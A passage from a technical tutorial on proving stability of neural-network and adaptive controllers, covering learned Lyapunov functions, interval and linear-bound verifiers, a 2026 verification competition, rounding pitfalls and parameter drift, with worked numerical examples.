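which is never positive. The loss is therefore zero at every possible sample, yet every start beyond |x| = 1 runs off to infinity. V peaks at |x| = 1 and slopes down on both sides, so it falls for states that converge and also for states that escape. Lyapunov's strict condition fails only at the two points x = ±1, which random sampling will almost never hit.

Adding a margin to the conditions widens those two points into intervals. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) requires V ≥ ε|x|² and dV/dt ≤ −ε|x|². With ε = 0.01, the example violates the second condition for |x| between about 0.96 and 1.04, where ordinary sampling can detect the violation. The margin also rules out V = 0.

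Complete checks are slow, so Hu and colleagues run faster searches first. One takes sampled states and runs 60 steps of gradient ascent on the loss. Another, particle swarm optimisation, moves a population of states towards the worst violations found so far and needs no gradients. They call dReal only when these searches find nothing. In one example, they drew 30% of the starting states from the edge of the excluded ball, where proofs fail most often.

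### What the 2019 results established

Chang and colleagues started each controller from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for the linearized plant. Their results are below. The paper gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

| System | States | Learning time | Falsifier time | Distance from target within which the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
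| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Wheeled vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ducted fan (aircraft landing in hover) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | not stated |
| Humanoid balance, as a three-link pendulum | 6 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.5 |

The last column describes the domain that the solver checked, and the certified sublevel set has to fit inside it.

These results showed that the loop could handle six-state systems with non-polynomial dynamics, but the guarantees are weaker than the paper's phrase "provable guarantee of stability" suggests. For the two six-state systems, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical difficulties in dReal. They also note that the learned controllers were almost always linear, so the experiments provide little evidence about neural-network controllers.

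The excluded ball is another limitation. The paper's condition applies the bound ε to the squared distance, so the value of 0.01 used for the humanoid excludes a ball of radius 0.1, a fifth of the verified distance. Nobody has proved that V decreases inside this ball, so the result is an ultimate bound rather than asymptotic stability. Even that bound holds only if a sublevel set surrounding the ball fits inside the verified domain.

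The size comparisons are also hard to interpret. For the pendulum, the paper gives the LQR region as an ellipse with diameters 6 and 0.1, and the sum-of-squares region as one with diameters 1.75 and 1.2. It describes the learned region as three times the LQR one. Three times the area of the first ellipse is about 1.4, which is less than the second ellipse's 1.6, so the threefold figure presumably refers to some other LQR region. The paper also shows trajectories escaping from the sum-of-squares region but reports that this function passed the complete check, and both cannot be true for the same controller and region. Because the method changes the controller along with V, a larger region may be due to either. Richards and colleagues' comparison avoids this ambiguity because every function in it had to certify the same controller.

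### Closing the gap at the target

Hu and colleagues deal with the excluded ball by using a second Lyapunov function inside it. Write the closed loop as Ax plus a remainder that shrinks like |x|². For V₂ = xᵀPx, with P from a semidefinite program built on the Lyapunov inequality,

dV₂/dt ≤ −(λ − K|x|)|x|²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of −(AᵀP + PA) and K depends on P and on how sharply the dynamics curve. V₂ therefore falls within a distance λ/K of the target. If the excluded ball lies inside a sublevel set of V₂ within that distance, the main function brings the state to the ball and V₂ brings it to the target. If the ball is too large or A is unstable, the algorithm rejects the controller and retrains.

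Hu and colleagues use neural-network controllers, with one hidden layer of 80 tanh units in the two three-state examples. In a chaotic Lorenz system, the excluded ball had radius 0.1, and the calculation allowed up to 0.83. For an iron ball levitated by a magnet, the radius was 0.04 and the limit 0.062, in coordinates scaled to run from −1 to 1. That second margin is thin, given that they only estimate the curvature bound K, by taking the largest value over many sampled states. If the true K were more than about 1.5 times the estimate, the levitation proof would fail. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although a trajectory controlled by V₂ can swing somewhat outside it before converging. Rigorous bounds on the curvature over a slightly larger ball would fix both problems. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos bound the network's curvature with a formula in the weights instead of sampling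 it.

### Enlarging the certified region

The basic loss is lower when V satisfies the conditions, but it does not depend on the size of V's sublevel sets. Chang and colleagues therefore added a term that controls how fast V grows with distance. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos optimise the region directly. They count a grid state as certified if V falls there and at every grid state with an equal or lower V. Their loss is minus the number of certified states, smoothed so that it can be minimised by gradient descent.

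On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, with a 50 × 50 grid and 512 hidden units, the network's region came close to the true one and was clearly larger than the quadratic function's ellipse. Optimizing the quadratic with the same loss barely enlarged the ellipse, which suggests that the gain came from the network's more flexible shape. The paper includes plots but no areas or running times. After training, dReal checked a small square around each certified grid state, and any states that failed were discarded along with all states at higher V. The grid limits this approach to small systems because 50 points per axis make 2,500 states in two dimensions and about 15.6 billion in six.

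Another route starts from an equation whose solution gives the region of attraction exactly. The Massera-type function from the first section, V = −ln(1 − x²), climbs to infinity at the edge of the region, which makes it awkward for a network to learn. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov used a bounded version, W = 1 − e^(−V), which satisfies

∇W · f = −φ(x)(1 − W), with W(0) = 0,

for a chosen positive definite φ (here a plain function, not a network). Under mild conditions the region of attraction is exactly the set W < 1. In the running example φ = 2x² gives W = x², and W reaches 1 at |x| = 1, as it should.

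A network can learn W by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of Zubov's equation at sampled states. The boundary doesn't have to be known in advance, because the solution locates it. But a small mismatch doesn't prove stability, because the right-hand side vanishes at both the target and the boundary, and even a slight error can give dW/dt the wrong sign near either one. In the running example, if the error in dW/dt is at most 0.01, the sign is certain only for |x| between about 0.07 and 0.997. A verified Zubov method therefore certifies a set W ≤ c with c slightly below 1, and handles the neighbourhood of the target separately.

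### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A function can satisfy every condition and still be hard to verify. Verifiers compute an upper bound on dV/dt over a box of states, and this bound is usually higher than the true maximum. In the running example with V = x²/2, dV/dt = x⁴ − x² is at most −0.08 for x between 0.3 and 0.6. But if we bound the two terms separately, x⁴ can be as large as 0.13 and x² as small as 0.09, so the upper bound is +0.04, which doesn't prove that dV/dt is negative.

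*Certified training* penalizes the verifier's upper bound on dV/dt over boxes, rather than dV/dt at sampled states, so gradient descent favours functions with tight bounds. The bound must be differentiable. Li and colleagues point out that the linear bounds in their verifier are, and list training controllers that are easy to verify among its uses. The verifier can also process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Early in training, however, the bounds may be too loose to give much information about the real violations, which is a reason to combine certified training with counterexamples.

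Reducing the computation needed for verification matters most when the controller receives measurements of only part of the state. In this setting, called *output feedback*, an estimator reconstructs the missing variables, and its estimates become part of the closed loop's state. The two-state glucose model with a two-state estimator therefore needs a V of four variables, and the controller, the estimator and V have to be trained together. Hu and colleagues leave output feedback and high-dimensional systems to future work.

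### When the model comes from data

All these methods need f to compute dV/dt. Hu and colleagues estimate it from recorded data, assuming that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. The list of candidate functions may include some that the dynamics don't use. For the running example, the list might be x, x³ and u, with true weights 0, 1 and 1. Three independent, noise-free measurements of x, u and dx/dt then determine the weights exactly. If the list left out x³, the fitted model would be wrong, and the theorem would not apply no matter how much data there was.

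With noise, the data are consistent with many models, and V must fall for all of them. Let f̂ be the fitted dynamics. The error in f̂ at a given state is an unknown matrix D, limited by a known noise bound Δ, times a vector w that can be computed from the data. The condition becomes

2∇V · f̂ + α|∇VΔ|² + |w|²/α < 0

for some positive number α. The last two terms bound the worst effect that D can have, and training adjusts α along with the networks. Hu and colleagues certified a controller for an inverted pendulum this way, from 50 samples with an error of at most 0.01 in each measured derivative. Oddly, more data made the proof harder, because their bound on the total noise grows with the number of samples. They could still certify the pendulum with 1,000.

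These assumptions are hard to meet with a patient. The method needs measured derivatives, but a glucose sensor gives only separate readings. If each reading can be off by 5 mg/dL and readings come five minutes apart, the estimated rate of change can be off by 2 mg/dL per minute, which is as large as a rapid fall. The samples must also be varied enough to separate the effects of all the listed functions. Hu and colleagues drew states and inputs at random from the whole domain, which is easy in simulation but would be unethical with a patient, because it would mean driving their glucose through its dangerous range.

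### Formulas proposed by AI models

Language models and other transformer networks can also propose candidates for V as explicit formulas. Finding V for a given system is hard, but one can generate any number of solved training examples by choosing V first and then constructing dynamics that lower it, such as −∇V plus any motion along V's level sets. However, systems constructed this way may not resemble the ones engineers need to certify.

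How a candidate was found doesn't affect the proof, because a wrong guess fails the check. Formulas are most attractive for systems with short equations. For example, the non-polynomial function for Liu and Fitzsimmons's cubic system takes only a few symbols to write. A closed loop containing a trained network has no short equations to give a model that proposes formulas, so this approach suits a plant under a simple controller better than one under a network.

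### How a failed search shows itself

A tiny certified region can result from a poor Lyapunov function V or a poor controller, and simulation helps distinguish the two. If trajectories that start just outside the region converge, V probably has the wrong shape, and a more flexible function or a loss based on region size may help. If they diverge, the true region of attraction ends there, and only a different controller can enlarge it.

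When the loss settles above zero, the domain may contain states that no V can cover. In the running example, a loss with a margin cannot reach zero on any domain that includes x = 1, because x = 1 is an equilibrium and dV/dt is zero there for every V. An actuator limit moves the other equilibria towards the target, so even a smaller domain can include one. Poor settings can also keep the loss above zero, so it helps to check them before concluding that the domain is too large. A large ε may require faster convergence than the actuator can deliver, and poorly balanced penalties can lead training to satisfy one condition at the expense of the other. For the levitated ball, whose coordinates span only thousandths of a unit, Hu and colleagues weighted positivity four times as heavily as decrease.

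Sometimes a candidate has near-zero loss and no known counterexamples, but the solver still cannot confirm it. This often happens near the target, where V and dV/dt both approach zero and a small numerical error can change their sign. The same problem occurs elsewhere when the conditions hold by a margin smaller than the solver's precision. A separate local proof, a smaller network or certified training may resolve it. Another option is to relax the conditions until the solver accepts them, as Chang and colleagues did for their six-state systems, but this proves a weaker result, and the claim has to state the relaxed inequality.

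## Checking the conditions at every state

A drone moving in a vertical plane has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and their rates of change. Suppose a trained V satisfies Lyapunov's conditions at a million states drawn at random from a six-dimensional box, but violates them in a small cube whose side is 5% of the box's. The cube fills 0.05⁶ of the volume, about 16 parts in a billion, so there is a 98% chance that no sample falls inside it. An evenly spaced grid can miss the cube too, because a million points give only ten values per axis, and the cube can fit between them.

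Samples can support a proof if we also know how fast dV/dt can change between them. In the running example with V = x²/2, dV/dt = x⁴ − x². Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the slope of dV/dt is at most 1.12 in size, and dV/dt is −0.0099 or lower at every grid point. If the points are 0.0167 apart, every state is within 0.0084 of a grid point, so dV/dt can rise by at most 0.0094 and stays negative. About 50 points therefore prove the decrease on this interval. Richards and colleagues used a grid and margin of this kind to certify their regions. However, the whole grid must be fine enough for the place where dV/dt is closest to zero, and with six state variables, 50 points per variable would mean about 16 billion points.

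### Interval checking by hand

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a formula with a range, so a single calculation covers every state in that range. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, x⁴ is at most 0.130 and x² is at least 0.25, so x⁴ − x² is at most −0.12.

For x between 0.8 and 0.9, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.656 − 0.64 = +0.016, which is inconclusive. The true maximum is −0.154. The bound is too high because it combines the largest x⁴, at x = 0.9, with the smallest x², at x = 0.8. Splitting the interval at 0.85 reduces this mismatch and gives upper bounds of −0.118 and −0.066, so both halves pass.

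For this formula, an interval from a to b (with a > 0) passes exactly when b² < a. Eight intervals are enough to cover 0.1 to 0.99, and twelve reach 0.999. No number of intervals reaches 1, where dV/dt is zero. The check therefore needs more and more intervals near the edge of the region of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos similarly found, in two dimensions, that the counterexamples lay on the border of their estimated regions.

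On the interval from 0 to 0.1, the upper bound on dV/dt is +0.0001. If we split the interval at 0.05, the right half passes and the left half fails, and the same happens each time we split the failing half again. The leftmost interval always contains x = 0, where dV/dt is exactly zero, so no correct upper bound there can be negative, even with better arithmetic.

### What to do about the target

The simplest remedy is to leave a neighbourhood of the target out of the check. In the running example, checking 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 proves that V falls at a rate of at least 0.38V in that region. A state starting at 0.9 must then come within 0.1 of the target in at most 11.6 units of time (it actually takes 3.0) and stay there, a guarantee called an ultimate bound. The state could still circle forever or stop at a different equilibrium inside the excluded neighbourhood. An unexplained error of 2 mg/dL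 would hardly matter to someone using an insulin pump, but the claim should include the figure.

To prove convergence as well, we can divide out the part that vanishes. For 0 < |x| ≤ 0.1,

(dV/dt)/x² = x² − 1 ≤ −0.99,

so dV/dt ≤ −0.99x², and the target is asymptotically stable. For a general system, the local proof by linearisation from the previous section does the same, given a reliable bound on the nonlinear remainder. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos derive one and exclude a ball of radius 10⁻⁴ from the solver's search. That radius is justified only if their formula gives at least 10⁻⁴ for the trained network, and they do not report the value.

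Another option is to allow a small error in the inequality itself. In an introductory example for a discrete-time system, Li and colleagues use a verifier to check that the next value of V is below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. If this holds, V must shrink whenever it exceeds 10⁻⁵, but it need not fall below that level. This again gives an ultimate bound, although the size of the neighbourhood is now implicit in the tolerance.

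### Keeping trajectories in the checked box

Many verifiers accept only boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, but Lyapunov's argument requires a sublevel set, which is usually curved. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would be too strict. In the running example, it would rule out the box |x| ≤ 1.2, even though the sublevel set |x| < 0.9 inside it meets the conditions.

Li and colleagues solve this with conditions that a state can satisfy in more than one way. In discrete time, let g(x) be the next state, B the box, and V a function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For some ρ > 0 and some κ between 0 and 1, the verifier must show that every x in B satisfies

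V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

Every trajectory that starts in B with V < ρ then converges to the target. The next state is in the box and has a smaller V, so the same condition applies to it, and V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at each step. The requirement g(x) ∈ B is needed because a discrete trajectory can jump out of the box, and outside it a neural network V may take any value.

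In continuous time there are two conditions, with 0 < c₁ < c₂ and κ > 0:

- at every x in B, ∇V · f ≤ −κV, or V > c₂, or V < c₁;
- at every x on a face of B, f · n ≤ 0, or V > c₂, where n is the outward normal of the face.

The second condition makes the flow point inward wherever a trajectory could otherwise leave. Together, the conditions imply that a trajectory starting in B with V ≤ c₂ stays in that region, reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and keeps V ≤ c₁ from then on.

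For the glucose loop, take V = 2.7y² + yy′ + 2.5(y′)², which decreases everywhere except at the target, and the box |y| ≤ 40, |y′| ≤ 40. At y = −40 and y′ = −10, glucose is at 70 mg/dL and falling, so the trajectory leaves the box even though V is decreasing. The face condition requires V > c₂ at such states. Requiring the whole sublevel set to fit inside the box would limit c₂ to about 3,850. The face condition allows about 4,050, because the slightly larger set extends outside the box only where the flow points back in.

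Li and colleagues say that the continuous-time result "essentially" certifies a region of attraction, since the set V ≤ c₁ is small in practice. For a neural network, the size of this set needs a separate check, because if V also falls below c₁ in a distant corner of the box, a trajectory could settle there and still satisfy both conditions. Proving V > c₁ everywhere in the box outside a small ball around the target would rule this out.

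The same technique works for barrier functions. A control barrier function requires a suitable input to exist at every state, and Edwards and colleagues expected verifying this to take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues point out that when the input enters linearly and its permitted values form a polytope (a flat-sided set), the best input is always at a corner. The verifier therefore only has to check the corners, and there are 2^m of them when each of the m inputs has its own limits. In the running example with x ≤ 0.8 and |u| ≤ 0.5, the best corner is u = −0.5. At x = 0.8 the state still moves outward at a rate of 0.012, so the check fails, but it passes if the limit on x is lowered to 0.79.

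### Solvers with a tolerance

dReal, the solver behind many of the results in the previous section, automates the interval method. It accepts formulas that contain polynomials, sines, exponentials and tanh, over a bounded region. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the solver bounds the conditions on each box, discards the boxes that pass and halves the others. When a box that still fails is narrower than a tolerance δ, it stops and reports a violation there.

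Because of this stopping rule, a reported violation can be a false alarm, whereas a report of no violations proves that there are none. On the running example from 0 to 0.9, dReal would eventually report a tiny interval next to zero, even though nothing is wrong there. A smaller δ reduces false alarms but requires more splitting. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos set δ to a millionth of their grid spacing.

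The region has to be bounded because, as Hu and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide such questions over the whole state space when they involve sines or tanh. The solver Z3 can handle unbounded regions, but only for polynomials. Running time rises steeply with the number of states, as Chang and colleagues' falsifier times showed. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling partly to such solvers' limited use of graphics processors.

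### Mixed-integer and semidefinite programs

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), so it is either off or passes its input through. A *mixed-integer program* represents this with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, alongside continuous variables. If the dynamics and V are also piecewise linear, a solver can find the largest value of V(g(x)) − V(x) in the box. If that maximum is negative, the condition holds; otherwise, the solver returns a state that violates it. Both answers are exact up to the solver's numerical precision. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, about 10²⁴ for 80 neurons. Solvers can eliminate most of them without trying each one, but Li and colleagues still describe the approach as limited to fairly shallow networks.

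Semidefinite programs take another route and search for V and its proof together. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, apply them to discrete-time plants with polynomial dynamics. They describe each ReLU neuron exactly by

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0.

No polynomial equation describes y = tanh(z) exactly, so the proof has to cover a range of possible outputs. A simple description bounds y between −1 and 1 and between 0 and z. In the running example, the controller u = −tanh(x) stabilises the origin, but these bounds also include y = 0, which means no control, and the state then diverges from every non-zero start. Proving convergence therefore requires tighter bounds. For 0 < x ≤ 0.8, tanh(x) is at least 0.83x, and adding this bound and the corresponding one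 for negative x is enough to prove convergence from |x| ≤ 0.8. Detailleur and colleagues instead design activation functions that resemble tanh but have exact polynomial descriptions, which helps only if the engineer builds the controller from them.

A solution of the semidefinite program proves that the conditions hold, again subject to rounding, but a failed search is little evidence that they don't. Li and colleagues list semidefinite methods among those that typically scale poorly, while Detailleur and colleagues chose theirs partly because earlier work had applied it to large networks. Scaling probably depends largely on the degree of the polynomials. Each neuron adds variables for the current step and the next, so a controller with two states, 80 neurons and one output produces 166 variables. A quadratic expression in that many variables is manageable, but one of degree four or six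 quickly becomes too large.

### Linear bounds with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues develop, bounds a function by straight lines instead of constants. We can try this on the interval from 0.8 to 0.9 that interval arithmetic could not settle. Both x⁴ and x² are convex, so x⁴ lies below the chord joining its endpoints, and x² lies above its tangent at 0.85. Hence

x⁴ − x² ≤ (2.465x − 1.5624) − (1.7x − 0.7225) = 0.765x − 0.8399.

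This line is highest at x = 0.9, where it equals −0.151, just above the true maximum of −0.154. The interval passes without a split because x is treated as the same variable in both terms.

For a neural network the program does this one operation at a time. If the input z of a ReLU neuron can range from −1 to 3, the output lies below the line ¾(z + 1) and above αz for any α from 0 to 1. The α in the program's name refers to optimising these slopes. The program starts from the final inequality and works backwards through V, the dynamics and the controller. It replaces each operation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the operation's coefficient, until only the state variables remain. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. In continuous time the calculation must also include the gradient of V, which the program adds as extra operations.

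When the bound is inconclusive, *branch and bound* splits the box in two, bounds each half, and repeats this on any piece not yet verified. It can split along the longest side, but it usually works better to split along the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound.

A full run starts with a gradient search for counterexamples, then does a single bounding pass, and uses branch and bound only if both are inconclusive. The result is "verified" if every box passed, "unknown" if time ran out, and "falsified" if the run found a specific state that violates the conditions. Anyone can check that state by putting it into the formula, which makes "falsified" more informative than dReal's report of a suspicious box.

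### A Lyapunov task in competition

Li and colleagues claim much better scaling than dReal and similar solvers. A yearly competition provides an outside comparison of such tools, but dReal did not take part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

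One of the 24 benchmarks in that track concerns Lyapunov stability. It contains 80 problems about a planar quadrotor with six state variables, all built around a single network with 275 parameters. Each problem covers a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The time limits total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per problem. Eight of the 13 teams list this benchmark among those they entered.

To avoid sines and cosines, the benchmark's designers trained a small ReLU network to imitate the quadrotor and used it as the dynamics, so a solved problem is a proof about that network. The proof carries over to the equations of a quadrotor only if someone bounds the imitation error and shows that V falls by more than the error can add. The benchmark's description gives no such bound. Each proof also covers only one ring, and random rings need not cover a whole sublevel set. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark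 and trained the controller and V with a method meant to make verification easy, so other controllers of the same size may be harder to verify.

Another benchmark, cersyve, from a different group, checks learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six states. Its designers stress that the conditions must hold over the entire state space. Most of the other benchmarks concern small changes to an image or another data point. The high overall success rate is therefore weak evidence about Lyapunov problems.

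### When "verified" is wrong

These methods assume real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Just below 1, the numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If two quantities just below 1 each contain a few rounding errors and their computed difference is −6 × 10⁻⁸, the true difference could be positive. One defence is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another defence is to require a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, but this becomes impossible close to the target, where dV/dt goes to zero.

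Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that met the specification within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right, because one had proved the exact property and the other had found a violation of the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers stopped penalising a proof because of a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. That tolerance is large for Lyapunov conditions. In the running example, |dV/dt| < 10⁻⁴ whenever |x| < 0.01.

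The deployed controller also rounds its calculations. The same weights can produce slightly different outputs on a different processor or with a different order of operations, so the network in an insulin pump is not exactly the one the verifier analysed. The proof can include this difference as a small disturbance.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955, which its developer attributes in part to a late bug that wrote out invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. These totals include both false alarms and false proofs, but only false proofs are dangerous. They probably also miss some false proofs, because the right answer is usually unknown and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

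Two benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them with a solution and half without, so the organisers know every answer in advance. The other hides counterexamples where the usual gradient search is unlikely to find them. A user can run a simpler test by sampling states inside a box and checking whether the function ever exceeds the bound the verifier computed for it. Running two independently written verifiers is better still. Independent verifiers are becoming easier to produce. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months and had no recorded wrong answers. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

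Some tools can give answers that are too weak to support a Lyapunov claim about every state. SobolBox reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes an option that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### How the work grows

The number of state variables usually limits verification before the size of the network does. In the running example, interval arithmetic needed eight intervals to cover one variable from 0.1 to 0.99. At eight intervals per variable, a system with six variables would need about 260,000 boxes, and one with twenty would need about 10¹⁸. Checking a million boxes per second would take a quarter of a second for the six-variable system and more than 30,000 years for the other. Tighter bounds and well-chosen splits greatly reduce these numbers, and so does training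 for easy verification, which made one planar quadrotor controller five times faster to verify. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and every estimated variable or disturbance in the model adds a dimension.

Verifiers succeed on image classifiers with thousands of inputs and millions of parameters because those problems allow each pixel to change only slightly. Most neurons therefore stay on or stay off throughout the box, and the verifier can split on the few that switch instead of on the inputs. A Lyapunov condition, however, has to hold across the whole operating region, where many more neurons switch. The largest systems in the competition's two control benchmarks have six states.

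Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Detailleur and colleagues cite results showing that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller is a single neuron. So when a verifier returns "unknown" after a long run, the instance may be hard, the bound may be loose, or the controller may be unstable, and the output alone is not enough to determine which.

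## Proving stability while the controller keeps learning

When a controller updates its weights while running, every weight becomes an extra state variable, and the closed-loop system soon becomes too large for a verifier to check. Researchers in adaptive control, the field that studies such controllers, instead design the learning rule and the Lyapunov function together, so that a short algebraic proof covers every weight value at once.

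### The classic proof

Take the plant dx/dt = θx + u, where θ is an unknown constant. If the engineer knew θ, the controller u = −(θ + k)x would give dx/dt = −kx. The adaptive controller uses an estimate θ̂ instead, so u = −(θ̂ + k)x and

dx/dt = −kx − (θ̂ − θ)x.

The loop's state is now the pair (x, θ̂), and V has to measure both errors:

V = x²/2 + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ),

where γ > 0 will be the learning rate. Its derivative is

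dV/dt = −kx² + (θ̂ − θ)[(dθ̂/dt)/γ − x²].

The sign of θ̂ − θ is unknown, but the controller can compute everything inside the square brackets. The learning rule dθ̂/dt = γx² makes the bracket zero, which leaves dV/dt = −kx². The proof doesn't require evaluating V, which nobody can do because V contains θ.

Engineers arrived at this design after an earlier one, the MIT rule, failed. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the rule as a 1958 method that moves each parameter down the gradient of the squared tracking error. Autopilots were the main application, because aircraft fly under varied conditions (the X-15 that crashed in 1967 carried an early adaptive controller). The MIT rule could make a loop unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov call its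 cost function a partial Lyapunov function, because it included the tracking error but not the parameter error.

### Where the estimate ends up

Since V never increases, x and θ̂ stay bounded, and x goes to zero by LaSalle's principle. But dV/dt is zero whenever x = 0, whatever the value of θ̂, so θ̂ can settle at any value that keeps the loop stable.

In this example we can calculate where the estimate θ̂ stops, because x² + (θ̂ + k − θ)²/γ stays constant along every trajectory. With θ = 3, k = 1, γ = 1 and an initial estimate of 0, a state that starts at x = 1 grows to 2.24, because the controller is initially too weak, and then falls to zero while θ̂ settles at 4.24. If the state starts at x = 3, θ̂ settles at 5.61, and neither estimate is close to the true value of 3.

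The excursion occurs even when the state starts very near the target. From x = 0.01 the state still climbs to 2.00 before it converges, and from x = 0.0001 it climbs just as high but takes longer, so no single time limit for convergence holds for all small starting errors. In the terms Karafyllis and Krstic (2024) use in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, the loop has global asymptotic *output* stability, where the output is x and the estimate only has to stay bounded, but the stability is not uniform. They complain that many papers on adaptive control call weaker results "global asymptotic stability", so readers have to check each proof to see what it shows.

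A higher learning rate reduces the excursion. With γ = 100, the trajectory that starts at x = 0.01 peaks at only 0.2. But starting at x = 1 drives θ̂ to 12.2, four times the true value, and such a high gain is dangerous if the plant has any lag that the model omits.

### Persistent excitation

The estimate stops changing early because the controller learns from x, and x goes to zero. Suppose instead that x must follow a moving reference x_m with dx_m/dt = −kx_m + r, where r is a bounded command. Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error, and replace x with e in V. With u = −(θ̂ + k)x + r, the rule dθ̂/dt = γex then gives dV/dt = −ke². The tracking error goes to zero (by Barbalat's lemma instead of LaSalle's principle, because r varies with time), while x keeps moving.

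Let Φ(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. It is *persistently exciting* if there are a window length T and an α > 0 such that, for every time t,

∫ₜ^(t+T) Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives the classical theorem that the parameter error then goes to zero. In the example Φ is just x. If x follows sin t, the integral over each window of length 2π is π, so the condition holds. If x goes to zero, the integral over all future time is finite, so the condition fails.

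Φ also has to point in enough different directions when there are several unknowns. Suppose dx/dt = θ₁x + θ₂ + u and the controller holds x at 2. The data then determine only 2θ₁ + θ₂, so the (θ₁, θ₂) pairs (3, 0) and (1, 4) are indistinguishable however long the controller runs.

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the conflict between probing the plant and keeping it steady back to Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 work on dual control, in which a good input must do both.

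### A network in place of θ

Now let the unknown part be a whole function, dx/dt = f(x) + u. The controller approximates f by ŵᵀφ(x), where φ lists the outputs of fixed neurons and ŵ their adjustable weights. Suppose that some ideal weights w* achieve f(x) = w*ᵀφ(x) + ε(x) with |ε| ≤ ε̄. With u = −ŵᵀφ(x) − λx, V = x²/2 + |ŵ − w*|²/(2γ) and the rule dŵ/dt = γxφ(x), the weight errors cancel as before. What remains is

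dV/dt = −λx² + xε ≤ −|x|(λ|x| − ε̄).

V falls only while |x| > ε̄/λ, so we can no longer prove convergence to zero. *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) bases an insulin controller on this proof, which we examine in a later section.

It is tempting to conclude that |x| ends up below ε̄/λ, but this does not follow. While |x| is below ε̄/λ, V can rise through the weights, and the weights can later push x out again. Integrating the inequality over a long time shows that the root-mean-square of x is eventually at most ε̄/λ. A limit at every instant also requires bounded weights. If |ŵ − w*| never exceeds W, the ultimate bound is

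|x| ≤ √((ε̄/λ)² + W²/γ),

which is close to ε̄/λ only when learning is fast.

The excess over ε̄/λ can really occur. Suppose the network has a single weight and a constant output (φ = 1), and f jumps from −ε̄ to +ε̄ as x passes zero. The best constant approximation of f is 0, with a maximum error of ε̄. If √γ is much larger than λ, the loop settles into a permanent oscillation of amplitude 4ε̄/(πλ), about 27% above ε̄/λ.

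The result rests on several assumptions:

- A fixed ideal weight vector exists. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), on recovery from actuator faults, calls this a standard assumption. If the plant changes, w* moves, and dV/dt gains a term that the learning rule does not cancel.
- The state stays in a bounded region. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that the network's inputs must remain there for all time, since the approximation may fail outside. This makes the argument circular unless the engineer first shows that the region contains every state V allows, which requires a limit on the initial weight error.
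- Someone knows ε̄. The approximation theorems say that a large enough network can make the error as small as desired, but not how large the error is for the network in the device. Without a number for ε̄, the proof gives a bound of unknown size.

### Parameter drift

The ideal proof also assumes that no disturbance acts on the plant. With a constant disturbance d, the first example becomes dx/dt = θx + u + d. The learning rule dθ̂/dt = γx² can never lower θ̂, and x can no longer stay at zero.

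Write a = θ̂ + k − θ for the surplus gain. Once the initial transient has passed, x ≈ d/a, so da/dt ≈ γd²/a² and

a ≈ (a₀³ + 3γd²t)^(1/3).

The estimate therefore grows roughly as the cube root of time. With d = 1 and the earlier settings, θ̂ reaches about 16 after 1,000 units of time and 146 after a million, although θ is 3. Meanwhile x shrinks towards zero, so anyone who watches only x will think the controller is improving.

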